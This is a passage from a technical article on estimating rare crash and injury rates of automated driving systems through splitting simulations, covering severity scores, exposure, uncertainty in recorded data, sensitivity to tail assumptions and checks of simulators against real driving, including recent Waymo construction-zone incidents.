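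Counting encounters makes less sense for situations that last, such as following a lorry. The BMW framework then multiplies the share of driving time spent in the situation by the failure rate per hour while in it. Suppose a car spends 30 per cent of its time behind lorries and fails in one in a billion ten-second runs. An hour contains 360 such runs, so the rate is 0.3 × 360 × 10⁻⁹, or about one failure per 10 million hours. (The conversion of the OpenPilot result to one failure per 1,250 miles in effect used a share of 100 per cent.)

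*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) derives the allowed probability of an accident per encounter from a target accident rate. It divides the average time between encounters with pedestrians by the required average time between accidents of a given severity. If a car meets a pedestrian every 100 hours and may hit one at high speed only once in 100 million hours, the allowed probability is one in a million per encounter. A tester can use this figure to decide in advance how small a probability the splitting computation has to reach.

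### Near misses, collisions and injuries

The failure whose probability splitting estimates may be only a near miss, so calculating an injury rate also requires the probability that a failure is a collision and the probability that a collision injures someone. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) defines overall risk as the product of exposure, crash probability and the consequences of a crash, summed over all the scenarios in which the car is meant to operate.

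In one of the BMW framework's examples, a vehicle from a congested neighbouring lane partly blocks the car's own lane, on average once every 50 hours. A simulation with 100,000 samples gives a probability of 5.6 in 100,000 that such an encounter causes a severe or fatal injury. The rate of these injuries is therefore 1.1 per million hours, more than seven times the target for all scenarios together. The example's remedy is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The framework gives the rate an interval of plus or minus 19 per cent, but this covers only simulation error and treats the frequency of encounters as exact.

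The factors are not independent. High speed makes a collision both more likely and more harmful. A tester who takes the injury probability from general accident statistics is assuming that the automated car's collisions happen at the same speeds as those of human drivers. An automated car that avoids nearly all slow collisions but few fast ones would cause more injuries per collision than the statistics indicate.

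The estimate and the target must also count the same crashes. The BMW framework excludes collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system can't prevent, but a splitting computation that scores runs by time-to-collision includes them.

### A score that keeps falling after impact

Time-to-collision is zero for every collision, whether the vehicles hit at 2 metres per second or 25. Splitting on time-to-collision therefore can't sort collisions by severity or set further levels among them. The tester can still calculate an injury probability for each collision found, but if slow collisions are much more common than fast ones, the sample will contain few of the fast crashes that cause most of the serious injuries.

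A score that continues past impact solves this. It measures how close the vehicles are to colliding until they make contact, then falls further as the impact speed rises. The levels for a lane change might be 0.8 seconds, 0.4 seconds, contact, 5 metres per second, 10 metres per second, and so on. Every crash at 10 metres per second or more is also a crash at 5 or more, so the product of probabilities remains exact.

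*Estimation of Probability of Collision with Increasing Severity Level for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a US patent application, describes scores of this kind for use with subset simulation. In its example, a system causes light or moderate injuries once per 10 million hours and life-threatening injuries once per billion hours. If the simulation can't separate the two severities, the tester has to treat every failure as life-threatening, and the system misses its target of one per billion hours by a factor of 100. With the severities separated, the system meets both targets. The application is a sign of industrial interest in the method, but it doesn't show that any company relies on the method to approve a car.

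### Injuries in simulated cut-ins

Gyllenhammar and colleagues, who work at the Gothenburg company Zenseact, carried out this idea on the cut-in model with 15 inputs. Their score is

g = (1 + τ) − ( min(B, 1) + Δv ).

B is the *brake threat number*, the largest share of the car's braking capability that would have been needed at any moment to avoid a collision. Δv is the difference in speed between the two vehicles at impact, in metres per second, and is zero if they don't collide. Only B changes the score before a collision and only Δv changes it afterwards, so it doesn't matter that the score adds quantities with different units. The constant τ is 26.2 metres per second (94 km/h), the impact speed at which a published risk curve gives a 40 per cent chance of a critical or worse injury. Splitting stops once enough runs reach that speed.

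Counting only the runs in the last level would miss many injuries, because slower crashes injure people too. Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 leads to a collision. Of the collisions, 90 per cent are slow, with a 0.1 per cent chance of serious injury, 9 per cent are faster, with a 2 per cent chance, and 1 per cent are very fast, with a 30 per cent chance. The total is

0.001 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.3) = 5.7 in a million,

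and nearly half of it comes from the slow and faster crashes.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore use all the runs. At each level, they set aside the most dangerous runs, which become the starting points for the next level, and average the injury probability over the rest. They weight this average by the probability that a cut-in reaches the level but not the next one. At the last level, they average over every run. The sum of these weighted averages is the injury probability per cut-in. The risk curves are used only in this final calculation, so the same simulations give estimates for both serious and critical injuries.

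The system under test was an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, adapted from a standard software example. The researchers limited its view to 30 metres to imitate a sensor fault. Without this limit, crashes were so rare that a plain Monte Carlo reference would have needed several billion runs. They repeated the splitting computation 36 times.

| | Splitting, average | Splitting, standard deviation | Plain Monte Carlo |
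|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse injuries per million cut-ins | 21 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Critical or worse injuries per million cut-ins | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Simulated runs | about 96,000 per computation | | 193 million |

The levels worked as intended. Only a few runs at the first level ended in a collision, but by the fourth level all runs did, and by the sixth every collision was at 15 metres per second or more. Each computation used about 2,000 times fewer runs than the reference.

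The estimates, however, are about three times too high for serious injuries and four times too high for critical ones. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because the 36 results agree closely with each other and the reference has a random error of at most about 6 per cent. The two explanations that Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest don't account for it either. The first is that the risk curves may be unreliable at their ends, but both methods used the same curves. The second is that plain Monte Carlo can't sample the most severe crashes. To make up the difference, crashes with at least a 40 per cent chance of critical injury would have to occur in at least 1.7 of every million cut-ins. The reference would then contain more than 300 of them, and it contains none.

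The weights may explain part of the overestimate. The printed formula assumes that every level keeps the same share of runs, but the first level kept 5 per cent and the others 10. If the researchers used 10 per cent throughout, nearly all of the estimate would be twice as large as it should be. Correcting this would still leave the estimate 1.6 to 2.1 times too high. They could locate the error by comparing the share of the 193 million plain runs that pass each level with the share estimated by splitting.

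Comparing the numbers of runs also overstates the gain over plain Monte Carlo, because the reference is much more precise than a single splitting computation. To match splitting's spread of 12 per cent for serious injuries, plain Monte Carlo would need at most 11 million runs, about 110 times as many as splitting. This advantage disappears when the bias is included, because the splitting estimate for serious injuries is wrong by about 220 per cent, while plain Monte Carlo with the same 96,000 runs would typically be wrong by 125 per cent or less. An estimate that is reliably too high could still help show that a system meets its target, but only if the tester knows why it is too high and can expect the same for the next system.

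These figures are not yet injury rates. The model of cut-ins is a mixture of several normal distributions, and the researchers drew runs only from the one that produced the most collisions. To get a rate, a tester would need to know what share of cut-ins that distribution represents, repeat the calculation for the others, and multiply by the number of cut-ins per hour. The model also allowed some vehicles to start almost directly in front of the car instead of in the next lane, and splitting found many severe crashes among those starts.

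### Where the uncertainty in the rate comes from

TNO, a Dutch research organisation, has developed a method for the whole calculation, from recorded driving to an injury rate. It uses importance sampling instead of splitting, but exposure would be treated the same way with either. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) uses exposures from 63 hours of driving, in which 20 experienced drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times. Software searched the recordings for three types of scenario: a braking vehicle ahead, which occurred 20.6 times per hour, a cut-in (4.7 times) and a slower vehicle ahead (4.6 times).

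The system under test was a simple adaptive cruise control with a simulated human driver as a backup. Cut-ins were less than a quarter as common as braking by the vehicle ahead, but they caused an estimated 17.5 moderate or worse injuries per million hours, compared with 5.7 for braking. The backup driver prevented most of the harm when the vehicle ahead braked but almost none in cut-ins, which left too little time to react.

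In a later study, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, asked how uncertain such a rate is. They left out the backup driver and estimated crashes instead of injuries. If e is the exposure, p is the crash probability, and σₑ and σₚ are their standard errors, the variance of the rate is

e²σₚ² + p²σₑ² + σₑ²σₚ².

The error in the crash probability p comes partly from the limited number of simulations and partly from the limited number of recorded scenarios, which the researchers used to estimate how speeds and gaps vary in traffic. To measure the second part, they created 1,000 new data sets by sampling the recorded scenarios with replacement, then recalculated p for each by reweighting the existing simulations. The table gives each part of the error as a percentage of the estimate.

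| Scenario type | Crashes per hour | Error in exposure | Error in p from limited recordings | Error in p from limited simulations | Error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.151 | 6 | 21 | 1.8 | 22 |
| Cut-in | 0.009 | 11 | 73 | 4.8 | 75 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 0.042 | 7 | 55 | 1.4 | 56 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the limited recordings rather than the simulations. A perfect rare-event method would reduce the error for cut-ins only from 74.8 to 74.7 per cent. If the error from the recordings is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 3,400 hours of recorded driving instead of 63.

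Most crashes in the simulation came from unusual combinations of speeds and gaps, so a single recording could change the result. About 37 hours into the recordings, a driver travelling at 27.9 metres per second approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5, and adding this event visibly raised the estimated crash rate for slower vehicles. The cruise control in this test crashed in 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of encounters. For a system that fails once in a million encounters, the failures probably lie even further from the recorded data. Splitting can estimate that probability precisely for a given model of traffic, but it does not remove the error that comes from the recordings.

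### Overlapping and missing scenario types

The sum over scenario types counts a crash twice if it belongs to two types. When a vehicle cuts in and then brakes, the same crash may count both as a cut-in and as a braking vehicle ahead. The 2021 TNO study gives the correction for two types:

risk(A or B) = risk(A) + risk(B) − risk(A and B).

If the overlap is hard to estimate, a tester can leave out the last term. The sum is then an upper limit, but only if each type's failure probability includes the encounters in which something else is happening at the same time. The TNO case study simulates one other vehicle at a time. A car might cope separately with a braking vehicle ahead and a vehicle overtaking it, but crash when the overtaking vehicle blocks its only way around the braking one. Neither simulation includes that crash, so it is missing from the sum.

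A missing scenario type also makes the estimated rate too low. By the 3/N rule, a type that never appeared in 63 hours of driving could still occur as often as once every 21 hours. If it does, and the car fails in one in 10,000 such encounters, the estimate omits nearly five failures per million hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave the problem open, but compare it to estimating how many species remain unseen in a sample of animals. The 2021 study suggests starting with an existing list of 67 scenario types, though more will probably be needed for complicated roads. The BMW framework states that no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

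One partial check is to measure how much of a recorded drive the list covers. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, searched drone recordings of German motorways for ten types of scenario and found more than 200,000 examples. At least one type was present about 75 per cent of the time. Adding an eleventh type, "no vehicle ahead", would raise this to 100 per cent, but such a broad type increases coverage without identifying any new danger. The check also can't detect a scenario that isn't in the recordings.

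*TeraSim* (2025) doesn't need a list of scenarios. It simulates continuous traffic and counts crashes per mile directly, so overlaps between scenarios don't matter and the simulated traffic determines the exposures. In about 6,000 test drives, the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The software received the exact positions of everything around it, so perception errors did not contribute to the crashes. Counting crashes works at that rate, but for a car as safe as a human driver it would be as slow as any plain Monte Carlo test. Trajectory splitting might help in that case, though the estimated rate would still depend on how often the simulated traffic produces each kind of situation.

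## How errors in the simulated world change the estimate

Splitting estimates how often a system fails in the simulator, which may not be how often it fails on the road. Write p̂ for the estimate, p_sim for the exact failure probability in the simulator, and p_road for the probability in the real conditions that the simulator is meant to reproduce. Then

p̂ / p_road = ( p̂ / p_sim ) × ( p_sim / p_road ).

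The first ratio differs from 1 because of *sampling error*, which comes from using a limited number of runs, and the second because of *model error*, which comes from differences between the real world and the simulator, including its base distribution. Splitting reduces sampling error but does not change model error.

In the ideal lane-change example, 6,000 runs gave a sampling error of 23 per cent, and 600,000 runs would reduce it to 2.3 per cent. For a simulated failure probability of one in a million, the 95 per cent interval would then run from about 0.95 to 1.05 in a million. If the real car fails in eight of every million such lane changes, the extra runs make the estimate look more reliable without bringing it closer to the true rate.

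Norden and colleagues write of their own OpenPilot test that "no search algorithm can inherently correct for a poor simulation environment". Using several simulators helps only partly. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) estimates failure rates by combining fast, crude simulators with slow, realistic ones. At best, this corrects the errors of the crude simulators but not those of the realistic ones.

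### Where a simulator can be wrong

Camera-based policies depend on how the simulator draws the world. Real cameras also struggle in the bright sun and rain in which OpenPilot failed, but the glare in CARLA is a graphics effect, and the OpenPilot study can't show how many of the failures are due to the effect rather than the camera software. (CARLA also had no radar, as noted earlier.)

Errors in vehicle dynamics matter most in near misses. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If the real tyres and road allow only 7.2, the same car is still moving at 6.3 metres per second (14 mph) after 25 metres, so a very near miss in the simulator would be a collision in reality.

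Timing errors are easier to overlook. In a real car, the parts of OpenPilot send each other messages without waiting for replies, so the order in which they run can vary. Norden and colleagues made the control software run in a fixed order and use the simulator's clock. They also moved the final stage, which turns the planned path into steering and throttle commands, into the simulator, where it ran 20 times a second instead of 100. These changes kept the computation manageable and made runs repeatable, as splitting over scenario settings requires. But such a simulation can't produce a crash caused by a late message.

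Errors in how simulated road users behave can make the estimated failure rate too low or too high. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out in front of them, the policy can make manoeuvres without crashing that would cause a crash in real traffic. If they follow recorded paths and never react, they will drive into the back of a car that slows down sensibly.

A perception error model can get the average number of detection mistakes right but their sequence wrong. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle ahead in 10 per cent of images, and a crash requires six misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of six in a row starting at a given image is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If each miss raises the chance of missing the vehicle in the next image to 50 per cent, because the same shadow or spray is still there, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5⁵, or about 3,100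 in a million. Checking only the average miss rate would not reveal the error in a model that wrongly treats the misses as independent.

Researchers also choose what varies in the simulation. Innes and Ramamoorthy varied only the perception errors to keep their experiments manageable, so their failure probabilities apply to one fixed pattern of traffic.

Even if every simulated run is realistic, the estimate can still be wrong if the base distribution produces some kinds of run too often or too rarely. According to Norden and colleagues, how to build and validate this distribution is an open research question.

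### How sensitive the tails are

Suppose a run fails if a random disturbance, such as the error in a measured gap, is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its average. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution, the probability of failure is 1.02 in a million. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than the tester believes, the threshold is only 4.32 true standard deviations above the average, and the probability is 7.9 in a million, about eight times as high. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent smaller, failure is about a sixteenth as likely as the tester believes.

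The same error hardly matters for common events. It raises the chance of exceeding one standard deviation only from 16 to 18 per cent, but it multiplies a failure probability of one in a billion by 25. Splitting makes it practical to estimate smaller probabilities, and a given error in the inputs changes these by the largest factor.

A 1 per cent error in the disturbance's standard deviation changes the one-in-a-million probability by 26 per cent, which is more than the sampling error of 23 per cent. Measuring the standard deviation that precisely takes about 5,000 independent observations, even if the disturbance is normally distributed.

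The shape of the distribution can matter more than its width. If the disturbance has the same standard deviation but instead follows a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails), the failure probability is about 170 in a million.

A tester can measure some of this sensitivity without any more simulation, because splitting already supplies a sample of failing runs. If the base density changes from b to b′, the new failure probability is

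p′ = p × ( mean of b′(x)/b(x) over the failing runs ).

An even simpler formula works for small changes in a parameter θ. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the relative change in p per unit change in θ as the mean, over the failing runs, of the derivative of log b(x) with respect to θ. In the normal example, let z be the disturbance in standard deviations and θ the logarithm of the standard deviation. The derivative is then z² − 1, and its mean over the failing runs is 23.5, so each 1 per cent of error in the standard deviation changes p by roughly 23.5 per cent.

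The Cramér–Rao inequality, the standard way to bound the sensitivity without any failing runs, gives a limit of 1,400 in this example. Dupuis and colleagues call it "rather useless" for rare events because the bound grows like 1/√p. Their own bound gives 31. It holds for every event with the same probability, so a tester can use it to find parameters that hardly matter before running any rare-event computation. All of these formulas apply only to known parameters of the base distribution, so a tester can't use them to predict the effect of better tyres or a different rendering of rain.

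### Data that stop before the tail starts

Testers usually estimate the base distribution from recordings, which contain few or no extreme values. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) studied how this affects a rare-event estimate when the sampling error is negligible. They added up independent random inputs and asked how often the total exceeds a high threshold.

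In one experiment, the true probability was about one in 100,000. Removing the top 0.1 per cent of the input distribution eliminated nearly all of that probability when the inputs were heavy-tailed (t distributions with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom). The error was smaller for inputs with lighter tails.

They then built the input distribution directly from data, for totals of ten inputs and the same target probability. With light tails, 1,000 data points gave estimates scattered around the true probability, and 100,000 gave estimates that were mostly within 50 per cent of it. With heavy tails, estimates from 100,000 data points were still nearly always too low, and it took a million to reach about the same accuracy as 1,000 gave with light tails. For totals of 100 inputs and a probability near one in 10 million, more than three quarters of the estimates for the heaviest tails were close to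 zero even with 100 million data points.

The reason is that the two kinds of total become extreme in different ways. A light-tailed total becomes extreme when many inputs are each somewhat larger than usual, much as the rocket misses the pad when many moderate gusts add up. Ordinary data describe such values well. A heavy-tailed total becomes extreme when one input is enormous and the others are normal, similar to a crash caused by one driver who brakes far harder than anyone in the recordings. The estimate then depends on values that the data may not include.

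The usual way to measure this uncertainty is to resample the data, but Huang and colleagues found that resampling greatly understates the error when the data have heavy tails. This happens even when the number of data points approaches 1/p, because no resampled data set can contain a value larger than the largest one recorded. Fitting a special distribution to the tail helps somewhat but can add bias. De Gelder and Op den Camp used resampling to calculate their error of 73 per cent for cut-ins, and the same calculation could badly understate the error for a much safer system.

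### Why general closeness is not enough

A simulator's developers may be able to show that it is close to reality overall. One common measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Since failure is an event, a distance of d guarantees that

p_road ≤ p_sim + d.

This bound is useful when failures are common. In one example from *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), the estimated distance between two distributions of trajectories is about 0.129. If the simulated failure probability is one in a million, adding that distance means the true probability could be as high as 12.9 per cent. Even a distance of 0.001, which would be remarkably small for a traffic simulator, allows about a thousand failures per million runs. For failures this rare, the bound is useful only if the distance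 is also around one in a million.

Showing that the distance is so small would take an enormous amount of real driving. Ruling out even one kind of run that the simulator lacks and that occurs once in a million real runs would take about 3 million real runs. If none of those runs failed, they would be enough to show, without the simulator, that the failure probability is below one in a million.

Comparing only the results of runs, rather than whole trajectories, is easier but leaves the same problem. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) adds to the simulated failure rate an allowance α, the most that the distribution of a run's cost may differ between simulation and reality. In a test on a simulated walking robot, the bounds held at the stated confidence whenever the difference stayed within α. The paper acknowledges that choosing α may be hard,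 and for very rare failures α would have to be as small as p. The worked example in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* uses an error tolerance of 0.02 for a near-miss rate of about 0.03. That tolerance is 27 times the sampling error of its 50,000 simulated runs and 20,000 times a failure probability of one in a million. The paper leaves rare failures for later work.

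A limit on the *density ratio* is more promising because it multiplies p instead of adding to it. If no run is more than twice as likely in reality as in the simulator, failures can't be more than twice as likely either. But small ratios compound over the many steps of a run. If the real probability density of each step is at most 1.01 times the simulated one, the ratio for a run of 100 steps can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. For a run of 200 steps, which is ten seconds at 20 steps per second, it can reach 7.3. If the limit per step is 1.05 instead, the ratio for 200 steps can reach about 17,000.

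These are worst cases, since every error would have to make failure more likely. But a steady bias, such as simulated drivers who always brake slightly too early, does cause errors in the same direction at every step.

The ratio may also be unbounded. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than the simulated one, the density ratio is 0.91 at the centre and 6.4 at 4.75 standard deviations, and it keeps growing. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, call a fixed bound untenable in many cases, because it requires the real tails to shrink at least as fast as the simulated ones.

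### Situations the simulator never produces

So far, the simulator has produced every kind of run, though perhaps with the wrong probability. It may also leave some out. If a fraction q of real runs belong to a kind that it lacks, and the policy fails in a fraction r of those, then

p_road = (1 − q) × p_sim + q × r,

assuming that the simulator is right about everything else. If one run in 10,000 is of the missing kind and 1 per cent of those fail, they add 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. A simulated failure probability of one in a million would then be half the true one. If the policy handles the missing situation so badly that half of those runs fail, the true probability is 51 in a million.

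Neither number is easy to get. It takes about 30,000 recorded runs, or 83 hours at ten seconds each, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the situation once, and someone has to notice that it matters. Estimating r takes many examples of the situation, because a single recording doesn't show how the policy would behave in the next hundred.

Closed motorway lanes are a recent example of an unusual situation that driverless cars have mishandled on real roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo's driverless taxis drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo had updated the software in all its driverless cars by 29 June.

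On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

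None of these reports describes what Waymo simulates, so its simulations may have lacked such closures, included them with the wrong details, or even predicted the failures. But the events show what a simulator would have to include to estimate their probability. According to the recall report, the May events may have happened because the software failed to recognize the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause can occur in simulation only if the simulated road contains a closure and another hazard at the same time.

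The events also came in groups, with seven cars on one day in May and three on one day in November. Seven cars that make the same mistake at the same roadworks are closer to one observation than to seven, so treating them as independent runs would understate the uncertainty in the rate. A base distribution for closures also has to describe how the cones and signs vary between sites, as well as how often a car meets a closure.

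The choice of score also affects the estimate. Waymo told Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. A splitting computation that scores runs by time-to-collision might count every one of these entries as safe. Waymo also says its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That average could be correct even if the cars have a serious weakness in one uncommon situation.

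### Failures that exist only in the simulator

Model error can also create failures. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) notes that failures found in simulation may not reflect how severe real ones are, and that a scenario that is safe in simulation may fail in reality.

Splitting is good at finding false failures because it keeps runs with low scores, whatever the cause. Suppose a bug makes a simulated driver freeze for a moment in one run out of 100,000, and 40 per cent of these runs end in a collision. The bug causes four collisions per million runs. If realistic collisions occur once per million runs, the simulated failure probability is five in a million, and 80 per cent of the failures are due to the bug.

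A tester who watches a few hundred ordinary runs will almost certainly not see a driver freeze. But at each level of splitting, runs with a frozen driver make up a larger share of the survivors, until they dominate the last population. They would also dominate the failures in a large enough plain Monte Carlo sample, so splitting has correctly estimated the failure probability of a faulty simulator. However, splitting brings out rare behaviour that few people have checked, and a fault that occurs once in 10 million runs starts to matter only when the tester estimates probabilities that small.

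The tester can at least see these faults by replaying the failing runs. If 80 per cent of those runs involve a frozen driver, multiplying the estimate by the remaining 20 per cent brings it back to one in a million. Fixing the bug and running the computation again is better, because the false failures also take up places in the population. If only one survivor in 100 leads to a realistic crash, the algorithm can easily lose that survivor's line, as in the earlier calculation of lost ancestors.

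False failures are harder to identify when the simulator's error is subtle. For example, simulated glare twice as strong as real glare looks reasonable on replay. Replaying failures also can't reveal where the simulator makes a difficult situation too easy, because runs that should have failed don't appear among the failures.

### Comparing two policies

Developers often hope that comparing two policies in a simulator is more reliable than estimating either policy's failure probability. Even if both estimates are wrong, they come from the same simulator, so the errors should cancel and the better policy should still have the lower estimate.

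Sometimes this is right. In the single-disturbance example, suppose policy A fails when the disturbance exceeds 4.75 simulated standard deviations and policy B fails when it exceeds 4.5. B then fails in 3.4 of every million simulated runs, 3.3 times as often as A. If the true standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than the simulated one, A fails in 7.9 runs per million and B in 21.5, which is 2.7 times as often. The simulated probabilities are too low by factors of six to eight, but the ratio changes much less. Every disturbance that makes A fail also makes B fail, so no change in the base distribution can make A fail more often than B.

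The order can reverse when the policies fail in different situations. Suppose A relies on cameras and B also has radar but plans its manoeuvres less well. (The figures are invented.)

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million runs outside fog | 1 | 2 |
| Share of runs in fog that fail | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Total per million if 1 run in 100,000 is in fog | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Total per million if 1 run in 10,000 is in fog | 6 | 3 |

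If the simulator makes fog ten times too rare, it ranks A above B, although B fails half as often as A on the road. A more precise splitting estimate would only make the tester more confident in the wrong choice. The ranking changes when one run in 40,000 is in fog. This break-even point may be more useful than either total failure rate, because the tester can ask whether fog could plausibly be that common.

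A simulator is more likely to rank two controllers in the wrong order if one is a learned policy trained in that simulator, because the policy may have learned to depend on the simulator's mistakes. The walking-robot policies described earlier are an extreme case. A conventional controller that looked slightly worse than them in their learned simulator could easily have been far better under real physics calculations.

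### Estimates that allow for the worst

A *distributionally robust* estimate accounts for model error. The tester defines an *ambiguity set* of distributions close enough to the simulator's that any of them might be the real one, and reports the highest failure probability among them. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) builds such a set around the distribution of a simulator's trajectories. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does something similar for a system that is already running, and gives the example of a simulated robot and a real one in a laboratory.

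The answer depends heavily on how the tester measures closeness. Total variation distance gives the weak bound described above. *Relative entropy*, another common measure, is the average logarithm of the density ratio. Being an average, it hardly registers a large ratio in a region that is almost never visited, which is where the failures are. Birrell and colleagues therefore use *Rényi divergences*, which are based on higher powers of the ratio and so respond strongly to the tails. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) introduced the underlying bounds. For failure probabilities, with b for the simulated density and r for the real one, the bound becomes

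p_road ≤ p_sim^(1 − 1/a) × ( mean of (r/b)^a over ordinary simulated runs )^(1/a), for any a above 1.

The next table applies all three measures to the normal example. For each measure, the ambiguity set is just large enough to include the true distribution, whose standard deviation is 10 per cent larger than that of the simulated distribution.

| Measure of closeness | Distance | Upper bound on failures per million runs |
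|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.046 | about 46,000 |
| Relative entropy | 0.0097 | about 1,500 |
| Rényi divergences | depends on a | about 15 |

The true figure is 7.9 per million, so the Rényi bound is too high by a factor of less than 2, and the other two are too high by factors of about 200 and 6,000. To guarantee at most one failure per million runs on the road, a tester using Rényi divergences would need a simulated failure probability of about one in 26 million. Splitting can estimate a probability that small with moderately more computation, but the car also has to be that safe in the simulator. With relative entropy, the simulated probability would have to be less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, and with total variation even a simulated probability of zero would not give the guarantee.

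The good result for Rényi divergences relies on knowing the exact density ratio far into the tail, which testers rarely do. Birrell and colleagues illustrate the usual situation with failure times for 124 lithium-ion batteries, very few of which lie in the tails. They treat the choice of ambiguity set as a modelling decision and describe each set as a stress test against one type of error in the tail. This is reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on how well the tester can guess how wrong the tails could be.

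The Rényi bound also fails if reality contains runs that the simulator can never produce, because the density ratio for those runs is infinite and so is the bound. The tester has to add a separate allowance for them. If 83 hours of fresh recordings, or about 30,000 ten-second runs, contain nothing that the simulator lacks, missing situations could still make up one run in 10,000 by the 3/N rule. In the worst case, the car fails in all of them, and the allowance is 100 failures per million runs, nearly seven times the Rényi bound for all other runs.

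## Checking a simulator against the road

Testers can set an allowance for simulator error only by comparing the simulator with something real. They can replay recorded drives, repeat simulated failures on a test track, put a real car among simulated vehicles, or compare simulated traffic with crash records. These checks cover different parts of the simulator, and most provide little evidence about events as rare as one in a million.

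### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest check is to rebuild a recorded drive in the simulator and see whether the driving policy behaves as it did on the road. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes and can draw new camera views if the car leaves its original path. It compared 138 episodes at intersections and 75 on curvy roads, using the same policy on the road and in simulation. The correlation between road and simulation was above 0.9 for both measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

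This suggests that the policy responds to the reconstructed scenes much as it does to real ones. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the values agree. If a simulator placed every vehicle a metre too far away, its distances would correlate perfectly with the real ones, but it would still miss collisions. Testers also can't assume that results from other simulators will correlate as highly with real ones. Luo and colleagues tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk in simulation and found a correlation of only 0.07 between its real and simulated errors in following speed commands.

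Replay also quickly becomes unrealistic when the car departs from the recorded path, as Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*. Rendering new camera views solves only part of this problem, because the other drivers also have to react to the car.

Replaying 213 episodes is not enough to show that a simulator is accurate for rare failures. Even if every episode had matched perfectly, serious mismatches could still occur in up to 1.4 per cent of drives, by the 3/N rule.

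### Repeating simulated failures on a track

A test track lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed simulation of a test site in Concord, California. In their scenario, a car running the Apollo 3.5 driving software turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

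About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to failure, and two that were comfortably safe, and repeated them on the track with a dummy pedestrian. Five of the eight track runs of the unsafe cases were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs of the safe cases were safe.

Individual runs matched less well. In one case, the minimum distance was 4.8 metres in simulation and ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs on the track. The researchers also re-simulated four of the track runs with their recorded timings. The largest deviations between real and simulated paths were about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while those between repeated simulations were 1 to 4. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

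To see what such a test says about a failure probability, let a be the chance that a simulated failure is also a failure in reality, and b the chance that a run that is safe in simulation fails in reality. Then

p_road = a × p_sim + b × (1 − p_sim).

With a = 5/8, b = 1/15 and p_sim = 0.02, p_road is 7.8 per cent, about four times p_sim. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately chose three of the five safe cases close to failure.

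When the simulated failure probability is one in a million, the real failure probability depends almost entirely on b. If b is even one in 100,000, the failures that the simulator misses outnumber those it predicts by at least ten to one. Fifteen safe runs out of 15 would show only that b is below about 18 per cent. Repeating simulated failures on a track is a good way to find out which of them are real, but it can't show how many failures the simulator misses.

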